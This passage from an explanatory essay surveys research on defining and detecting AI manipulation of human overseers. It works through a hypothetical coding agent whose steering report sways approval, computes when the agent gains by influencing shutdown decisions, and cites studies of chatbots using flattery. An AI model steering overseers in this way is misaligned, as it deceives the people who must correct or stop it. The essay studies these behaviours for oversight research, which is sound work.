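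*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition under which a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, so intent does not require a humanlike mind. This definition separates planned influence from incidental influence, but an overseer who trusts an overconfident report is equally misled whether or not the system planned the influence. The paper also treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but notes that the proxy sometimes fails. For instance, a clear layout may help overseers without their noticing it, and an agent that openly asks for approval ten times may still wear them down.

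Scrutiny is the easiest criterion to test experimentally. After overseers give their instruction, researchers could point out that the test did not involve OpenCode and ask whether they want to change it. Suppose that 62 of every 100 overseers approve after the steering report and 30 of them then withdraw their approval, while 26 of every 100 approve after the neutral report and 5 of them withdraw. The gap between the reports would shrink from 36 points to 11, so most of the effect would disappear once overseers looked more closely at the evidence. The remaining 11 points would not necessarily reflect reasonable persuasion, since some people stick to an earlier answer to seem consistent.

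### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) made non-manipulation one of four conditions for an AI system that accepts correction. Such a system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

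If an AI system still gains when its programmers hold a false belief, penalising manipulation during training only gives it a reason to look for forms of influence that the penalty's definition misses. Soares and colleagues therefore want to remove the incentive to manipulate.

They study a simple case in which the system acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the system acts again. It earns the value of its task if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. For the plugin, suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and that an honest report leads the overseer to say "stop" half of the time. A steering report costs the agent 1 unit of task value but cuts the chance of "stop" to 20%. The expected rewards are

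honest report: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c

steering report: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2c = 7.2 + 0.2c.

The agent gains by steering whenever c is below about 7.3. When c is above about 10.7, it gains instead by spending 1 unit on something alarming that raises the chance of "stop" to 80%. Setting c to 10, the most the agent could earn without an interruption, removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues show that this works in their simplest model, but they knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

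In this model, the manipulative action gives up some task value to change the chance of a shutdown. Soares and colleagues point out that such a trade is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent might take extra trouble to ensure that people can correct the programs it creates, and this might convince its programmers that they need not press the shutdown button. The extra effort would have made a shutdown less likely, but by giving the programmers a good reason. Neither the size of an effect nor the agent's willingness to sacrifice something for it can therefore define manipulation.

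### Judging behaviour instead of intent

The 2015 condition concerns what a system attempts, which a trial of its reports cannot observe. Carey and Everitt propose a behavioural alternative called shutdown instructability. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests a shutdown, S = 0 that the system shuts down, and U the value of the outcome to the human, with 0 as a neutral level. The definition has three parts:

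- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests a shutdown, the system always shuts down. The "do" means that this must hold even for requests that the system's own behaviour would never have led to.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | I] < E[U with S = 0 | I], then H = 0, where I is the information the human has. The human requests a shutdown whenever, on that information, it would be better than letting the system continue. The system must ensure that this is always so.
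- **Caution:** E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down would not, on average, leave the human below the neutral level.

Without the caution requirement, a coding agent could delete the old, working plugin before asking for approval of the new one, and a vigilant overseer might then have to let it continue. Carey and Everitt prove that a system with all three properties has an expected value of at least zero for the human.

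For the plugin, we can treat any instruction other than "deploy" as a shutdown request. Suppose a working plugin is worth 1 to the company, one that hangs is worth −2, and holding the plugin back is worth 0. If the evidence leaves a 50% chance that OpenCode will hang, deploying it has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. A vigilant overseer would hold the plugin back, but some overseers approve it after either report, so neither report ensures vigilance. If the chance of a hang is only 10%, deploying it has an expected value of 0.7 and no shutdown request is necessary. Both reports then satisfy the condition, although the steering report still raises approvals by 36 points.

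Vigilance therefore depends on whether overseers stop the agent when they should. To establish that, researchers would need to compare two reports and also know how good the work was.

Carey and Everitt argue that a behavioural definition is easier to test because it requires no access to the system's internals. However, it permits some manipulation, even manipulating someone into being vigilant. A system could also influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as it did enough good to make continuing worthwhile. In their example, a system cures cancer and also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power.

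Vigilance and caution also depend on the human's true values. A company can roughly estimate what a broken plugin costs, but nobody can write down everything a person cares about. If designers could do that, they could build a system to pursue those values directly and would need instructions much less.

### Removing the incentive to influence

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues require less knowledge of what people want. Designers identify a "delicate" state, a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and that deliberate action could easily harm. A person's political beliefs might be one. They then choose a default action, estimate what the delicate state would have been after it, and score every other action as if the delicate state had that value.

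In one of the paper's simulations, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the person's position is the delicate state, the agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route.

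The score has the same form as Y(1, M(0)), the cross-world outcome in the natural direct effect. Suppose designers reward the coding agent for approvals, treat the overseer's belief as delicate, and use the neutral report as the default. The neutral report scores 0.26 and the steering report scores 0.44, so training would still favour the steering report. Its pressure raises approvals without changing beliefs.

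Treating the instruction as delicate too would give both reports the same score, but the agent would then have no reason to write a useful warning either. Causal indifference trains a system to prepare for either instruction while ignoring its own influence on which one it receives. Carey and Everitt point out that such a system likewise has no incentive to inform the human properly.

An agent without an incentive to influence people may influence them anyway. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and their method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable. The preferences in their recommendation simulation were not stable, since they drifted even when the system chose articles at random. Knowing how an agent was trained is therefore no substitute for randomising its reports and comparing the instructions people then give.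 Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. When an interaction lasts several turns, experiments cannot identify the effects that the method rewards.

### A standard from human deliberation

Another approach is to compare an AI system's influence with that of a process people already accept. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and give their views again. People who disagree about tax policy may still agree that this is a fair way for people to change their minds about it.

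The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 US participants and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their assigned topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. All participants rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

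About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. Across proposals, the average changes were positively associated with the changes in the polls, for questions about US politics (p = 0.02) and about chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel conversations showed no such association, so merely using a chatbot does not explain the result. The six models had similar effects.

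But the average gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed in the AI conversations (+0.03 points on the 0-to-10 scale, p = 0.71), while in the polls it shrank by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

They also acknowledge that similar changes in opinion do not show that the models changed minds the way deliberation does. In the plugin example, a company could ask panels of developers to examine the evidence on 50 plugins and record how their instructions changed. An agent that wrote steering reports only for good plugins would move overseers in the same direction as the panels, even if it did so entirely through pressure. Disagreement with the panels would not prove manipulation either, because the agent may have found a fault the panels missed.

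### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

If manipulation had to be covert, making people aware of it might be enough to protect them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to raise this awareness with 150 participants, who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. At ten points, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or claiming to have human memories, and participants chose whether to follow its suggestion. They could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

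The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five conditions. A separate program, shown as an animated dog, monitored the conversation and warned two of the groups when it detected a tactic.

| Condition | Suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% | 10.7% |
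| Warnings that participants could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warnings had a statistically significant effect on how often people followed the suggestions. In one choice, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who received dismissable warnings. Yet these warnings did not significantly increase flagging or participants' later ratings of how much manipulation there had been. Overall, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages.

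People can therefore resist a tactic without reporting that they noticed it. They can also notice a tactic and still be swayed by it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who correctly identified that an assistant was steering their choices still often picked the option it promoted. Likewise, an overseer who reports noticing that an AI was steering them toward approval may still have approved because of the steering.

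The study does not show how much the tactics changed people's choices, because every group encountered them. Participants might have followed many of the suggestions even without the tactics. The warnings may also have made people more sceptical in general, since the program raised about four alarms per person at points where the script contained no tactic. For the plugin, researchers could randomise the warning and the type of report independently. A useful warning would lower approvals after the steering report much more than after the neutral one.

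### Whether a principled line exists

Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely enough to build its avoidance into a very capable AI system. People's goals are partly undecided and change with what they learn and whom they talk to, so an AI system can't simply leave those goals as they are. Both good counsel and manipulation change people's goals.

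According to Byrnes, people usually identify manipulation by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we see the action as Bob's. But this treats a free choice as one with no earlier cause, and every choice has earlier causes. The better a system can predict how people respond to what it tells them, the less this way of thinking will restrain it. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't, and a system could describe its own behaviour just as favourably.

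Byrnes also finds problems with the alternatives. One alternative is to compare what people want with what they would have wanted if the system had done nothing, but true information can also change what people want. Another is to build a system with no stake in what people end up believing. Byrnes thinks such a system would explain things badly, because a good teacher notices confusion and works to remove it.

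In the discussion below the post, Max Harms distinguished people's plans from their ultimate values. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes only their plan to go there, whereas intense stories about pigs suffering may change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that the original criticism may have been overstated, but saw no good way to build this distinction into the kind of AI system the post discusses.

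John Wentworth argued that a precise concept of non-manipulation probably exists. He reasoned that a general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones, so any capable mind must have some way to keep the processes that solve them from overwriting one another's goals. That mechanism might also give us a definition of non-manipulation. Wentworth admitted that his argument does not identify the mechanism, and Byrnes doubts that human minds contain such separate processes.

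Abram Demski preferred to speak of legitimate and illegitimate changes of mind. A change is legitimate if the person would have trusted their new opinion before they held it. Someone may refuse heroin even if they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the judgement they would have after taking it. Demski expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values, but researchers could still use the idea by asking overseers beforehand which influences they would want to act on. Most would probably accept the result of a live test, and many might reject a reminder that colleagues are waiting.

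Other commenters offered more practical answers. One suggested letting people decide, by telling a system to avoid anything they would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. Another objected that a system with strong aims of its own might steer people away from asking the right questions. Another proposal was that the system should aim for people to understand the evidence, not to reach a particular conclusion. For the plugin, designers could reward the agent when overseers can correctly state what the test covered, whatever instruction they then give.

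Byrnes's objection is strongest when an AI system changes what people ultimately want. In the experiment on value priorities described earlier, no fact could settle whether participants should have cared more about achievement after talking to a chatbot. The plugin is an easier case. The overseer wants a working program regardless of which report they read, and anyone can check whether OpenCode starts. A company can therefore set a reasonable rule for such reports without solving the general problem.

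### From a rule to an estimate

Mediation analysis becomes useful once someone has argued for a rule about which routes of influence are acceptable. The evidence researchers need depends on the rule.

| Rule for the agent's reports | Evidence needed | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording should not change the instruction if the facts are the same | Total effect | Steering raises approvals by 36 points |
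| A report may convince overseers that the change is safe, but may not win approval in any other way | Test of full mediation, or the direct effect | At least 6% of overseers approve by another route; the direct effect is 18 or 24 points |
| A report may ask for approval, but may not make overseers more confident than the evidence justifies | Effect on belief, then the indirect effect | 30 points more believe the change is safe, which adds 12 or 18 points to approvals |

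The strictest rule doesn't require mediation analysis because the experiment already holds the facts constant. Under the other two rules, the same estimates can support or weaken the case that the agent manipulated the person. The 6% figure and the direct and indirect effects are valid only under the assumptions described earlier.

An indirect effect can come from manipulation rather than honest persuasion. The steering report contains no extra evidence, so the additional belief it creates comes from its wording. A direct effect can also be harmless. If one report mentioned that the old plugin was easy to restore, overseers might sensibly approve the new one without becoming any surer that it was safe. Researchers would have to measure that reason as a second mediator before treating the direct effect as a breach of the rule.
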